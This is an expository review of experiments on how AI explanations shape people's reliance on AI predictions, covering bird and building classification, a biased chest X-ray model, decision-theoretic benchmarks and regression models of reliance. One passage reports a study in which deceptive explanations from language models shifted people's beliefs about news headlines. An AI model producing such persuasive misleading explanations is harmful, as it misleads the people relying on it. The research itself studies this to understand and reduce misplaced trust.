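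Some participants saw the three most similar photographs from the AI's training data, and others saw a sentence describing the bird. An explanation counted as right if it matched the species the AI had predicted, even if that prediction was wrong. For example, when the AI wrongly identified a bird as a yellow-breasted chat, three photographs of yellow-breasted chats counted as a right explanation. The experiment used such cases to test the effect of a sound-looking explanation for a wrong prediction.

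The results for photographs can be laid out in the same way as the bank's table. When the AI's prediction was right, the figures below are the share of people's initial mistakes that they corrected by switching to the AI's answer. When the prediction was wrong, the figures are the share of people's initially right answers that they abandoned for the AI's answer.

| | Photographs match the prediction | Photographs don't match | Difference |
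|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, right prediction | 56% | 40% | 16 points |
| Experts, wrong prediction | 71% | 43% | 28 points |
| Non-experts, right prediction | 91% | 65% | 26 points |
| Non-experts, wrong prediction | 96% | 94% | 2 points |

Experts used the photographs, but this did not protect them from errors. Matching photographs made them more willing to switch whether the AI was right or wrong, though the effect was statistically clear only when it was wrong (*p* < 0.01, against *p* = 0.10 when it was right). Non-experts gave up nearly all of their right answers whatever the photographs showed, so the content could make little difference.

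Morrison and colleagues suggest that people were responding to consistency, since three photographs of one species look more convincing than three of different species. Something similar may happen with text. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) cites an earlier experiment in which people noticed the consistency of a language model's responses more than their correctness.

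Some of the "wrong" explanations contained the right answer, which could also explain part of the 28 points. In one case, the AI called a Tennessee warbler an orange-crowned warbler and then displayed three photographs of Tennessee warblers. An expert who had already written "Tennessee warbler" would have taken these as confirmation. She would have relied on the explanation as evidence about the bird, not as a guide to the AI's reliability.

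Written descriptions had smaller effects. Non-experts corrected 89% of their mistakes when the description matched the prediction and 86% when it didn't. For experts the differences were 7 and 9 points, though the paper's text and plot give opposite directions for one of them. Many of the sentences were general enough to fit several species, so a mismatch was hard to spot. The researchers also varied the tone, from "definitely" and "clearly" to "might be", and found no effect on reliance.

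### Wrong reasons for right answers, and what people learn from them

If an AI gives the right answer for the wrong reasons, a person who follows it will decide correctly but may learn something false. Spitzer and colleagues tested this by asking 160 people to classify buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. The participants, split into four groups of 40, classified six buildings alone, then twelve with the support assigned to their group, then six more alone.

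GPT-4o supplied the predictions and the explanations, and the researchers kept only correct predictions. For the wrong explanations, they had the model describe features of a different style. These explanations were neither coherent nor factually correct, but they referred to things visible in the picture. The first row of the table is each group's final score minus its reported gain. The last row is a score for how well people could describe the three styles afterwards.

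| | No AI | Prediction only | Right explanation | Wrong explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before | 54% | 52% | 59% | 52% |
| Accuracy with support | 60.8% | 87.9% | 92.5% | 86.0% |
| Accuracy after | 51.3% | 65.4% | 72.5% | 63.3% |
| Describing the styles | 57.2% | 62.4% | 60.0% | 54.6% |

While the AI was available, people shown wrong explanations were 6.5 points less accurate than people shown right ones (*p* = 0.02). Every AI prediction was correct, so these losses came from people who overrode good advice. People shown wrong explanations were only about two points less accurate than people shown no explanation, a difference that could easily be chance.

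The paper's abstract reports that wrong explanations also impaired people's ability to do the task alone afterwards, but the evidence for this is weak. People who had seen right explanations ended up 9 points more accurate than those who had seen wrong ones (*p* = 0.085), but about 7 of those points were already there before anyone saw the AI. Accuracy improved by 13.7 points with right explanations and 11.2 with wrong ones, and the difference in improvement was not significant (*p* = 0.97). People with wrong explanations also ended up about as accurate as those who had seen only predictions.

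Somewhat better evidence suggests that wrong explanations affected how well people could describe the styles. Descriptions by people who had seen wrong explanations scored lower than those by the prediction-only group (*p* = 0.046), but not significantly lower than those by people who had seen right explanations or had no AI. Participants could open a correct summary of each style while they worked with the AI, which may have limited the harm. A longer experiment without that summary would be a tougher test.

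Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues (2024) also paired accurate advice with misleading explanations, using logic puzzles. They report that the explanations influenced people's decisions, and call this the "XAI halo effect".

### Persuasive arguments from language models

A language model can argue fluently for almost any answer, so researchers can easily keep an answer the same and change the arguments about it. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) did this with commonsense questions, collecting 3,000 human ratings of how plausible the answers were across 200 question-answer pairs. People saw an argument for the answer, an argument against it, or both, and their ratings shifted accordingly. They could have judged these answers from their own experience, so the arguments weren't simply filling gaps in their knowledge. But the study measured ratings rather than decisions, and a person may rate an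 answer as more plausible without choosing it.

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, tested wrong predictions paired with sound-looking explanations. Their AI labelled news headlines as true or false. Deceptive explanations increased belief in false headlines and reduced belief in true ones by more than a wrong label alone did, and the difference is the effect of the explanation itself. The effect was weaker when the explanation was logically invalid, so people were paying some attention to the content.

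In many real uses, people can't check an AI's answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) simulates that situation and compares several kinds of text that accompany a language model's answer. These include the model's *reasoning trace* (the working it writes out before answering), a summary of that trace, and a *post-hoc explanation* (written after the answer). Separate groups of people judged whether the answers were correct. Reasoning traces and post-hoc explanations made people accept more right answers and more wrong ones, which corresponds to an increase in both rows of the bank's table.

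Only one format, a pair of arguments for and against the AI's answer, improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. An argument against every answer could have just made people more sceptical of all of them. Since people became better at telling the answers apart, the two arguments must have differed in some useful way between right and wrong answers. This supports the idea that the comments in Cohen and colleagues' LSAT experiment helped because students could compare them. Adding a group that read two arguments *for* the answer would show whether the benefit came from the opposing content or from having more to read.

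*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) varies both the correctness and the tone of a model's visible reasoning steps to test whether trust depends on sound reasoning or on confident wording. Experiments that compare right and wrong explanations without controlling tone may confuse their effects, because a model may write more hesitantly when it is wrong.

### Explanations that expose a flawed model

A faithful explanation of a bad model can look bad. If the officer's list showed that a prediction of default rested on the applicant's postcode, she would have good reason to ignore the prediction. Regulators hope explanations will work as a safeguard in this way.

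Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested the safeguard with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Each clinician read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They diagnosed two patients alone and then six with AI predictions. A standard model made the predictions for three of the six patients, and a model with a deliberate bias, such as predicting pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over, made them for the other three. A random half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps of the regions that had most influenced the model.

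The heatmaps made the biased model's problem visible by highlighting signs of age, such as low bone density, in areas outside the lungs, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team meant these flaws to be obvious.

| Change from 73.0% accuracy without AI | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
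|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

If clinicians had used the heatmaps to spot the bias, the heatmaps should have helped far more with the biased model than with the standard one. They helped by 2.3 points with the biased model and 1.5 with the standard model, so their effect was almost the same. The estimate for the biased model is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the heatmaps may have undone more than half of the damage from that model or made it slightly worse.

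The result doesn't show why the safeguard failed. Clinicians may not have looked at the heatmaps, or may have seen the highlighted bones without realising what they implied about the prediction. Jabbour favours something like the second possibility, saying that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. Showing another group the biased predictions with false heatmaps centred on the lungs could help to distinguish these possibilities. If those clinicians made the same decisions as the others, the location of the highlights probably didn't affect anyone's decisions.

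### Do results from artificial explanations apply to real tools?

In a deployed system, the same model produces the prediction and the explanation, and the two tend to be wrong together. Researchers break that connection when they substitute a placebo explanation or pair a correct prediction with a wrong explanation. People may then react in ways that look foolish in the experiment but would be sensible with a deployed system.

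The bank's table shows how much this can matter. Its officers respond to the content of explanations. Other officers might ignore the content and follow 75% of right predictions and 55% of wrong ones. In the experiment, where all four combinations are equally common, both groups would be right 60% of the time. But in the real tool, right and wrong explanations might each appear on half of the applications, with predictions correct 90% of the time when the explanation is right and 50% of the time when it is wrong. The officers who respond to content would then be right on 70% of applications and the others on 66%, although both groups would follow the AI equally often. The first group would do better because a mismatch between explanation and prediction would now be a sign that the prediction may be wrong.

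This affects how to read the bird experiment. Morrison and colleagues took their predictions and explanations from a real model, but chose them so that a mismatch carried no information about whether the prediction was right. They also chose them so that the AI was right half the time, although it had been right on 86% of the 1,864 images they selected from. They describe people as deceived if mismatched photographs led them to abandon a right prediction. With the same model in ordinary use, that caution might have helped.

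The objection is weaker for the clinical experiment because, although the bias was artificial, the heatmaps came from the models whose predictions they explained. It is also weaker for language models, whose explanations of their own answers can differ from the process that produced them, as Spitzer and colleagues point out. These models can give a right answer with a wrong explanation without any intervention by researchers. However, Spitzer and colleagues prompted for their wrong explanations and left out features that people could have recognized as false by checking the picture, so natural errors may be easier to catch.

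Artificial material is common in this field. Seven of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used a simulated AI. Such experiments can show that people respond to the content of an explanation, and in which direction. To predict the effect on decisions in a particular bank or hospital, a researcher also needs to know how often each of the four combinations of right or wrong prediction and right or wrong explanation occurs there, and weight the results accordingly.

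## Comparing people with an ideal decision-maker

A loan officer who follows a wrong prediction can still have judged well. If the AI is right on 90% of applications like this one, following it is her best choice, even though she will be wrong one time in ten. To separate poor judgement from bad luck, Guo, Wu and colleagues compare people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and uses it as well as possible.

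The ideal decision-maker knows how often applicants default, and how often the officer and the AI are right on each kind of file. When she sees a file, she updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule and chooses the option with the highest expected score. She can't know whether an applicant will default, so some of her decisions turn out wrong too.

### Choosing between two recommendations

In this framework, a decision-maker sees a case and two recommendations, one from a person and one from an AI, and chooses which to follow. The person's recommendation is the answer she would give without the AI. In a bank, the same officer makes the first recommendation and the final choice. Her *reliance level* is the probability that she chooses the AI's recommendation when it differs from her own:

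γ = Pr(final decision = prediction | prediction ≠ initial decision)

In a two-step experiment, this is the switch fraction. To judge whether it is too high or too low, Guo, Wu and colleagues calculate four scores:

- The *baseline* is the score from the better of two fixed policies, always following the AI or always keeping the person's answer.
- The *benchmark* is the ideal decision-maker's expected score when she chooses case by case.
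- The *benchmark at the person's reliance level* is the ideal decision-maker's expected score if she has to follow the AI exactly as often as the person did, but can pick the cases.
- The *behavioural score* is what the person actually achieved.

The benchmark minus the baseline, written Δ, is the most that anyone could gain by choosing between the two recommendations case by case. Two losses, both measured as shares of Δ, account for the distance between the person and the benchmark:

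- reliance loss = (benchmark − benchmark at the person's reliance level) / Δ
- discrimination loss = (benchmark at the person's reliance level − behavioural score) / Δ

Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss from following it on the wrong cases.

### A worked example

Suppose a loan officer and the AI disagree on 100 applications. Fifty are familiar, from salaried applicants like those in the AI's training data, and fifty are odd, from people with unusual incomes. The AI is right on 45 of the familiar applications and 15 of the odd ones. Because the only options are to approve or refuse, the officer's own answer is right on the other 5 familiar applications and 35 odd ones. She follows the AI on 35 randomly chosen applications of each kind.

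| | Follows the AI on familiar cases | Follows the AI on odd cases | Expected right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always keeps own answer | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Always follows the AI (baseline) | 50 | 50 | 60 |
| Ideal decision-maker (benchmark) | 50 | 0 | 80 |
| Ideal decision-maker who must follow the AI 70 times | 50 | 20 | 72 |
| The officer | 35 | 35 | 54 |

The possible gain is 80 − 60, or 20 right decisions. The officer's reliance loss is (80 − 72)/20, or 0.4, and her discrimination loss is (72 − 54)/20, or 0.9. The losses add up to 1.3, which is more than 1 because she makes 6 fewer right decisions than the baseline.

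The ideal decision-maker would fall short of the usual standard, which is a score of 1 on both measures. She follows the AI on five familiar cases where it is wrong and overrides it on fifteen odd cases where it is right. Her relative AI reliance is 0.75 and her relative self-reliance is about 0.88, and nobody with the same information could expect to do better. Using 1 as the ideal therefore penalizes people for errors they could not have avoided.

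By the framework's definition, the officer over-relies on the AI, because she follows it in 70% of disagreements, while the ideal decision-maker follows it in 50%. Yet if she cut her reliance level to 50% and still chose at random when to follow the AI, her expected score would fall from 54 to 50. Her reliance loss would disappear, but her discrimination loss would rise to 1.5. If she accepted every prediction, her expected score would rise to 60, although her reliance loss would be 1.

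This is because reliance loss assumes that people choose perfectly which cases to rely on the AI for. For someone who can't tell familiar cases from odd ones, the best policy is to follow the more accurate advisor every time. Guo, Wu and colleagues acknowledge that, in practice, trying to reduce one loss will probably affect the other. In the example, this effect is large enough to reverse the obvious advice.

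Signal detection theory splits the officer's shortfall differently. Berger and colleagues write the accuracy of a person with an AI as the sum of three shares of cases: those where both are right, those where only the person is right and she rejects the advice, and those where only the AI is right and she takes it. The officer takes 70% of right advice and 70% of wrong advice, so her *d′* is 0, which means she cannot tell right advice from wrong. The ideal decision-maker takes 75% of right advice and 12.5% of wrong advice, which gives a *d′* of about 1.8.

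An ordinary signal-detection analysis does not provide that second figure. The *d′* values of 0.31 and 0.38 in Mishra and colleagues' used-car experiment look low, but without a benchmark it is unclear how much higher anyone could have scored with those photographs and specifications.

### Three experiments reanalysed

Guo, Wu and colleagues applied the framework to three earlier experiments. In Lai and Tan's study of fake hotel reviews, people's accuracy rose as the interface showed more about the AI, from the prediction alone to random highlighting, similar examples, real highlighting and finally a statement of the AI's accuracy. The number of predictions people accepted rose in the same order.

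The reanalysis found that, despite these gains, always following the AI would have beaten the participants in every condition. The benchmark was only slightly above this baseline, because people's own answers added little to the AI's. Guo, Wu and colleagues conclude that the experiment was poorly suited to testing whether people with an AI can outperform the AI alone. A small Δ also makes the two losses unstable, because both formulas divide by it.

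Reliance loss was similar in the conditions with real highlighting and with stated accuracy, but discrimination loss was smaller when people knew the AI's accuracy. Guo, Wu and colleagues suggest that the accuracy figure helped people recognise the cases that the AI judged better than they did. This is a little puzzling, because the figure was the same for every review. Knowing it may have led people to override the AI only when they felt sure of their own answer, but the reanalysis doesn't test this explanation.

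In Bansal and colleagues' experiment with LSAT questions, the AI was about as accurate as the participants. People with the AI scored above the baseline in every condition, but well below the benchmark. They also followed the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, which is consistent with Bansal and colleagues' suspicion that explanations led to overreliance. Guo, Wu and colleagues attribute only a small proportion of the loss to overreliance, and most of it to people choosing the wrong questions on which to follow the AI. Explanations did not significantly reduce either kind of loss.

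If overreliance had caused most of the loss, a general warning about the AI's error rate might have recovered much of it. Because overreliance did not, Guo, Wu and colleagues recommend that designers use explanations that help people tell when the AI is likely to succeed and when it is likely to fail. They note that discrimination loss can come from misjudging either the AI's chance of being right or one's own, and their method does not separate these causes.

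The third experiment comes from *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* (Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton, 2021). Participants read a defendant's demographic details, current charge and criminal history, then estimated the probability of re-arrest and gave a yes-or-no prediction. Some saw the AI's assessment at once, while others answered first and revised their answers after seeing it. The original analysis found no clear difference in accuracy between the two procedures.

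Once Guo, Wu and colleagues compared each group with its own baseline and benchmark, they found that people who answered first had lower reliance loss but slightly higher discrimination loss. Answering first therefore seems to have brought people's overall reliance closer to the right level without helping them choose the right cases. The direction of this result is uncertain, though, because in an appendix that repeats the analysis by a second method, they write that the one-step condition "can improve the reliance loss", which seems to mean the opposite.

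They also conclude that people were better at estimating probabilities than at giving yes-or-no predictions. Part of the difference comes from the score, which is 1 − (answer − outcome)², with re-arrest counted as 1 and no re-arrest as 0. Someone who correctly believes that a defendant has a 60% chance of re-arrest can expect 0.60 points for answering "yes" and 0.76 for answering "60%", because the second answer lets her hedge. Comparing people who had the AI with unaided people on the same task avoids this problem. People with the AI did better than people alone at estimating probabilities and about the same at yes-or-no predictions.

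Another reason the probability task fits the framework poorly is that the framework's ideal decision-maker has to choose either the participant's original figure or the AI's. A real participant who would have said 30% and sees the AI's 70% can answer 50%. Guo, Wu and colleagues leave extending the framework to such answers for later work.

### Why an explanation adds nothing for an ideal reasoner

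The ideal decision-maker in these reanalyses sees the case and both recommendations, but no explanation. Guo, Wu and colleagues leave out the explanation because it would not change her decisions. Guo, Ustun and Hullman formalize this observation and build a second framework on it.

Write *s* for the outcome, *x* for the file, *ŷ* for the prediction and *z* for the explanation. Since *z* = *E*(*ŷ*, *x*), anyone who has the file and the prediction, and knows the explanation method, can work out the explanation for herself. It follows that:

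Pr(*s* | *x*, *ŷ*, *z*) = Pr(*s* | *x*, *ŷ*)

The explanation doesn't change the ideal decision-maker's beliefs, so it doesn't change her best decision or her expected score either. Loan applicants with the same file and the same prediction all get the same list of features, so the list can't show which of them will default.

The full proof uses a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell. Under this theorem, if someone can produce one signal from another without knowing the outcome, the first can't be worth more than the second in any decision, whatever the payoffs. An ideal decision-maker can produce the explanation from the file and the prediction, and she can always ignore it, so her information is worth the same with or without it. By the same reasoning, she doesn't need the prediction either if she has everything the model received.

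The result depends on what information the ideal decision-maker already has. If the model uses a credit history that the officer can't open, an explanation that lists an old bankruptcy gives her a new fact. Unlike a real officer, the ideal decision-maker also knows how often each kind of applicant defaults. The officer might learn something about these rates from an explanation that shows similar past cases.

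Explanations can therefore help only people who fall short of the ideal. Guo, Ustun and Hullman describe two such people. One doesn't fully understand the file, perhaps because reading it closely takes too much effort, and the explanation makes the same information easier to get. The other has accurate beliefs but doesn't always choose the best option. She can compare the listed features with what she knows about lending, judge how likely the prediction is to be right, and decide how much weight to give it.

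A person who knows nothing about lending or about the model's record has no basis for that comparison. She would need an explanation that gives her direct information about the outcome, such as the probability that the prediction is correct. In *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, Jessica Hullman finds it ironic that researchers often don't count such probabilities as explanations.

This analysis narrows Fok and Weld's claim that an explanation must let people verify the prediction. A complete novice needs something close to verification, but an experienced officer can benefit from a list that proves nothing by itself if she understands lending well enough to make the comparison worthwhile.

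### Three values of an explanation

If explanations are worth nothing to the ideal decision-maker, her score can't be used to rank them, but it can show how much any explanation could help. Guo, Ustun and Hullman define three values to show whether the case contains useful information, whether people have yet to use it, and whether the explanation improves their decisions.

- The *theoretic value* is the ideal decision-maker's expected score with the case information minus her score when she knows only how common each outcome is.
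- The *human-complementary value* is her expected score with the case information and people's own decisions minus her score with their decisions alone.
- The *behavioural value*, as before, is people's expected score with the explanation minus their score without it.

The baseline for the theoretic value is an ideal decision-maker who has no recommendation and takes the same action every time. The earlier framework used the better of the AI and the person as its baseline.

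Suppose that 30% of a bank's applicants default and that every wrong decision counts equally.

| Decision-maker and information | Right decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Ideal, with only the default rate | 70 |
| Ideal, with the file | 85 |
| Ideal, with only the officers' own decisions | 77 |
| Ideal, with the file and the officers' own decisions | 85 |
| Officers, with the file and the prediction | 78 |
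| Officers, with the file, the prediction and the explanation | 80 |

The theoretic value is 15 decisions (85 − 70), the human-complementary value is 8 (85 − 77) and the behavioural value is 2 (80 − 78). The first two values show that the files contained useful information and that the officers had missed about half of it. An experimenter who saw only the behavioural value might call the explanation a failure. Even with the explanation, the officers remain five decisions below the best possible score.

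If the theoretic value had been 1 instead of 15, the small improvement would have been weak evidence about the explanation, because almost no improvement on the task would have been possible. Hullman recommends checking the first two values before testing the explanation on people, although the second check requires a sample of their own decisions. In *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory*, she stresses that the upper limit depends on the task and is the same for every explanation method. A bank could use this limit to decide whether an experiment is worthwhile, but not to choose between a list and a set of similar examples.

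The behavioural value is negative if the explanation makes decisions worse. It can also exceed the theoretic value if people without the explanation do worse than they would by taking the same action every time.

### House prices, X-rays and deepfakes

In one of Guo, Ustun and Hullman's examples, an estate agent estimates house prices from the year of construction, the number of bedrooms and the building material. An ideal decision-maker who knows only the general distribution of prices can use these features to reduce her average error by 24.2 percentage points of the sale price. If she already has people's own estimates, the features reduce it by only 9 points. People had evidently used much of the information in the features, so an explanation can add less.

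In their chest X-ray example, a doctor decides whether to order a biopsy for a patient who may have heart disease. The score is 1 for a biopsy on a patient with the disease, 0 for a biopsy on a patient without it, and a fixed amount *ε* for no biopsy. So the ideal decision-maker orders a biopsy whenever the probability of disease is at least *ε*.

Suppose that 20% of patients have the disease, and that the X-ray separates the quarter of patients with a 50% risk from the rest, who have a 10% risk. If *ε* is 0.3, the best policy without the X-ray is never to order a biopsy, and the average score is 0.30. With the X-ray, ordering a biopsy for only the high-risk patients raises the average score to 0.35, so the theoretic value is 0.05. If *ε* is 0.6, even the high-risk patients fall below the threshold. The X-ray is as informative as before, but neither it nor any explanation of what a model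 detected in it has value for this decision.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman used blood tests to determine which patients had heart problems. No doctor made the biopsy decisions, so they inferred them by applying a rule to eight findings in radiologists' written reports, such as an enlarged heart. If a radiologist noticed a sign of heart disease but didn't write it down because she had no reason to, the method counts it as information she missed.

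*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measures such unused information for other signals. The researchers trained five image models on 12,228 chest X-rays and validated them on another 6,115, again using blood tests as the right answer. Every model added information to the radiologists' reports and vice versa, so an ideal decision-maker would want both.

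They also reanalysed judgements by 5,524 people who tried to tell genuine videos from deepfakes. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the total available information value, and people's unaided judgements contained about 15%. The judgements people made with the AI's help contained only about 30%, so much of the information in the AI's predictions went unused.

The same method can suggest which parts of an instance people use. Knowing whether a video contained a flickering face would have improved on people's judgements more than on the AI's predictions, which suggests that people made less use of this clue than the AI did. This evidence is indirect, because a person may notice a flicker but give it the wrong weight, or respond to another feature that tends to appear with it.

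*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reaches compatible conclusions using a mathematical model. In the model, an ideal decision-maker never does worse with an AI than without one. Her gain shrinks as the AI's information overlaps more with her own and as she becomes more expert. If real people do worse with an AI, then under the model the cause is how they combine its information with their own.

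### When every case is unique

To calculate the benchmark, a researcher needs to know how often the AI and the person are right on each kind of case. That is easy if there are two kinds, each with fifty cases. But every hotel review or X-ray is different and has only one observed outcome, so the researcher can end up crediting the ideal decision-maker with knowing each right answer in advance.

In the loan example, an ideal decision-maker with this kind of hindsight would score 100 instead of 80. If she had to follow the AI 70 times, she would follow all 60 right predictions and 10 wrong ones, and score 90. The possible gain would be 40. The first of the officer's two losses would fall from 0.4 to 0.25, and the second would stay at 0.9. Worse, the benchmark would again count errors that nobody could have foreseen against the officer, which is the fault the framework was meant to correct.

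Grouping similar cases is the remedy, but the groups can also be too broad. If the researcher put all 100 loan applications into one group, the ideal decision-maker could do no better than by always following the AI. The benchmark and the baseline would both be 60, so Δ would be zero and the losses would be undefined.

Guo, Wu and colleagues handle this by calculating two versions of the benchmark. The overfitted version, which assumes the observed data match the true distribution exactly, gives an upper bound. For the lower bound, an algorithm sorts cases into clusters, and the researchers choose the number of clusters by checking whether decision rules learned from one part of the data work on the rest. Their main results for all three experiments use the overfitted version. The finding about Bansal and colleagues' experiment also holds in the clustered version, where discrimination loss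 is still the main source of loss and reliance loss is modest.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman point out that if the ideal decision-maker sees only groups of cases while participants in an experiment see the original cases, participants have more information and could in principle perform better. They advise showing participants the grouped version too. For X-rays, that might mean a composite of many images, which no radiologist would see at work. Even then, a prediction or explanation that the model computed from the original image could reveal details missing from the composite.

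### Private knowledge and unknown outcomes

A benchmark is an upper limit only if the ideal decision-maker has all the information that the person has. Suppose the officer learns from the employers' letters, which are not in the researcher's data, exactly which 15 of the odd applications the AI has judged correctly. If she follows the AI on those and on all the familiar ones, she makes 95 right decisions, above the supposed maximum of 80. A researcher who didn't know about the letters would calculate a negative loss.

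The ideal decision-maker can see the officer's initial decision, which reflects some of the officer's private knowledge. But "approve" doesn't show whether the officer was nearly certain or almost undecided. Methods that infer what people know from their decisions will miss that difference, so they may overstate the human-complementary value. Asking officers for probabilities would help.

The frameworks also require a right answer for every case. A bank learns whether an applicant would have repaid only if it makes the loan, so it has no right answer for the applications it refused. An experimenter can use old loans with known outcomes, but those applicants are not a representative sample, since they were all approved.

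### Whose payoff?

People can aim for the best score only if they know how the score works. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue that researchers should not call a decision biased unless they gave participants enough information to work out the best one. This information includes the possible outcomes, the payoff, and either how common each outcome is or a signal from which participants can derive its probability.

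Hullman, Kale and Hartline illustrate this with an imaginary experiment on booking flights. Participants start with $10 and lose 50 cents whenever they book a delayed flight or pass up a punctual one. They see the AI's prediction and its confidence, but nobody tells them how often flights are delayed or exactly what the confidence figure means. Those who also see explanations follow more wrong predictions, and the researchers conclude that explanations promote overreliance. Hullman and her colleagues object that even a perfectly rational participant could not have identified the best decisions. If the researchers assigned participants at random, the difference in behaviour would still be real, but they would have no standard for calling it a mistake.

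Much of the literature does not meet this criterion. Of 46 recent studies of AI-assisted decisions, 39 drew conclusions about flaws in human decisions, and only 10 of those gave participants a well-defined problem in at least one condition. The criterion is strict, and people at work rarely receive such instructions either. But an experienced officer may have learned the default rate from years of practice, unlike someone recruited online for a twenty-minute study.

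Hullman and colleagues can divide losses more finely when the problem is well defined. An officer may start with the wrong idea of how common defaults are (*prior loss*), fail to take in what the screen shows (*receiver loss*), give it the wrong weight (*updating loss*), or reach the right belief and still choose the wrong action (*optimisation loss*). Receiver loss and updating loss matter most for explanations, because the remedy for an officer not reading a list differs from the remedy for misjudging it. How to estimate each loss without bias is still an open problem.

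People may have reasons for a decision that the researcher's chosen payoffs leave out. A reader of Hullman's post imagines a loan officer who learns from an explanation that the AI rejected an applicant because she is trans and therefore has less job security. The officer might grant the loan on principle. If the score counts only defaults, the officer's decision may appear as a loss, though the explanation did what many people would want. Hullman agrees that a fuller account should cover cases where the decision problem is misspecified. Repeating the calculations for many different payoffs helps researchers who are unsure how to weigh defaults against lost customers, but not if every payoff omits the officer's reason.

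### A better score, by an unknown route

The 2025 paper by Guo, Wu and colleagues tested whether unused information predicts how much an AI helps people. They recruited 421 people to estimate the prices of 12 houses, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. Two of the six features shown had meaningless names, "Feature X" and "Feature Y", so people could make little use of them. One AI used all six features, and the other used only the four that people could understand. The researchers added noise to the first AI's inputs to make the two about equally accurate, with average errors of 14.3% and 14.5%.

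One group of participants saw only the AI's estimate, and a second also saw SHAP values for each feature. A third group saw SHAP values with highlighting on the features that gave the AI information missing from people's own estimates. The researchers identified these features using unaided estimates they had collected from other people beforehand.

| Shown with the six-feature AI's estimate | Reduction in average error, in percentage points |
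|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.96 |
| SHAP values | 5.88 |
| SHAP values with highlighting | 6.94 |

The behavioural value of SHAP values alone was therefore about zero, and adding the highlighting increased it by roughly one percentage point. Averaged over the three displays, the six-feature AI reduced people's errors by 6.24 points and the four-feature AI by 5.96. The ranking was as predicted, but the difference was small, even though the researchers had designed the task to give one AI information that people didn't have.

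These figures show that the highlighting changed performance, but not how. People may have moved closer to the AI's estimate on every house, which would have helped because the AI was fairly accurate. They may have moved closer only on houses where the two disguised features made a large difference. Or they may have revised their own view of what a fireplace or a garage is worth and paid no more attention to the AI than before. The note beside the highlighting said that the AI got a "significant amount of human-complementary information" from those features, which people could have taken simply as a recommendation to trust it.

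With the four-feature AI, people who saw the highlighting reduced their errors by only 5.31 points, less than that AI's average across displays. This counts against the idea that highlighting makes any AI more persuasive. But the four-feature AI did not use the disguised features, so it could never highlight them, and people may have concluded that its advice was less useful. The experiment recorded each person's estimate before and after the advice, so a researcher could calculate how far people moved towards the AI on each house. The behavioural value measures only the reduction in error, which would be the same however people reached their final estimates.

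## Statistical models that estimate the weight of each element

When a loan officer reviews a file, the facts in it, the AI's prediction and the explanation sometimes favor different decisions. A researcher can use these conflicts across many files to estimate how much weight she gives each element.

### A regression with three weights

Suppose the officer has to answer the question "Will this applicant default?" A *logistic regression* models the log-odds of a "yes", which is the natural logarithm of the chance of "yes" divided by the chance of "no":

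log-odds of "yes" = *w*₁ × file + *w*₂ × prediction + *w*₃ × explanation + officer term + case term

The file, the prediction and the explanation are each coded as +1 if they point to "yes" and −1 if they point to "no". The officer term is positive for an officer who says "yes" more often than her colleagues. The case term is positive for an application that gets more "yes" answers than its recorded facts predict. Without these two terms, the regression would count forty decisions by one cautious officer as forty independent observations.

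Suppose the weights are 1.0 for the file, 1.5 for the prediction and 0.4 for the explanation, and the officer and the case are both average.

| File | Prediction | Explanation | Log-odds | Chance of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Yes | −1.0 + 1.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 | 71% |
| No | Yes | No | −1.0 + 1.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 | 52% |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 1.0 + 1.5 + 0.4 = 2.9 | 95% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 1.0 + 1.5 − 0.4 = 2.1 | 89% |

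With the same weight of 0.4, the explanation's direction changes the chance of "yes" by 19 percentage points when the file and the prediction conflict, but by only 6 when they agree. An explanation can affect a close decision more than an easy one, so an experiment full of easy cases can make a useful explanation look unimportant.

The weights also depend on how consistent people are. If the officer became twice as erratic, all three weights would halve, but their relative sizes would stay the same. A researcher can therefore compare weights of 0.4 and 1.5 within one experiment. However, a weight of 0.4 in one bank and 0.8 in another doesn't show that the second bank's officers care more about explanations.

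Researchers already use regressions like this, usually with a term for what the interface showed. Cau and Spano found that high AI confidence added 1.22 to the log-odds of relying on the AI, enough to raise a 50% chance to 77%. Mishra and colleagues included a term for whether each used-car listing had an explanation. Such a term measures the effect of showing an explanation. To estimate *w*₃, a researcher also has to record which way each explanation pointed.

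When the answer is a number, the weights can be expressed as shares that sum to 1. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), people made a forecast, saw recommendations from a company's AI and a personal AI, and then revised their forecast. The fitted weights were 0.35 on their own first forecast, 0.37 on the company's AI and 0.28 on the personal AI. Researchers can estimate separate weights for the two AIs only because the AIs can recommend different numbers.

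### Signals that point the same way

An explanation rarely contradicts the prediction it explains. SHAP values, for example, add up to the difference between the model's output for an applicant and its average output, so a complete list of them nearly always points in the same direction as the prediction. If the explanation and the prediction always agree, the regression can estimate only the sum of their weights, which is 1.9 in the example. Weights of 1.5 and 0.4, 1.9 and 0, or 0.5 and 1.4 would all fit the decisions equally well.

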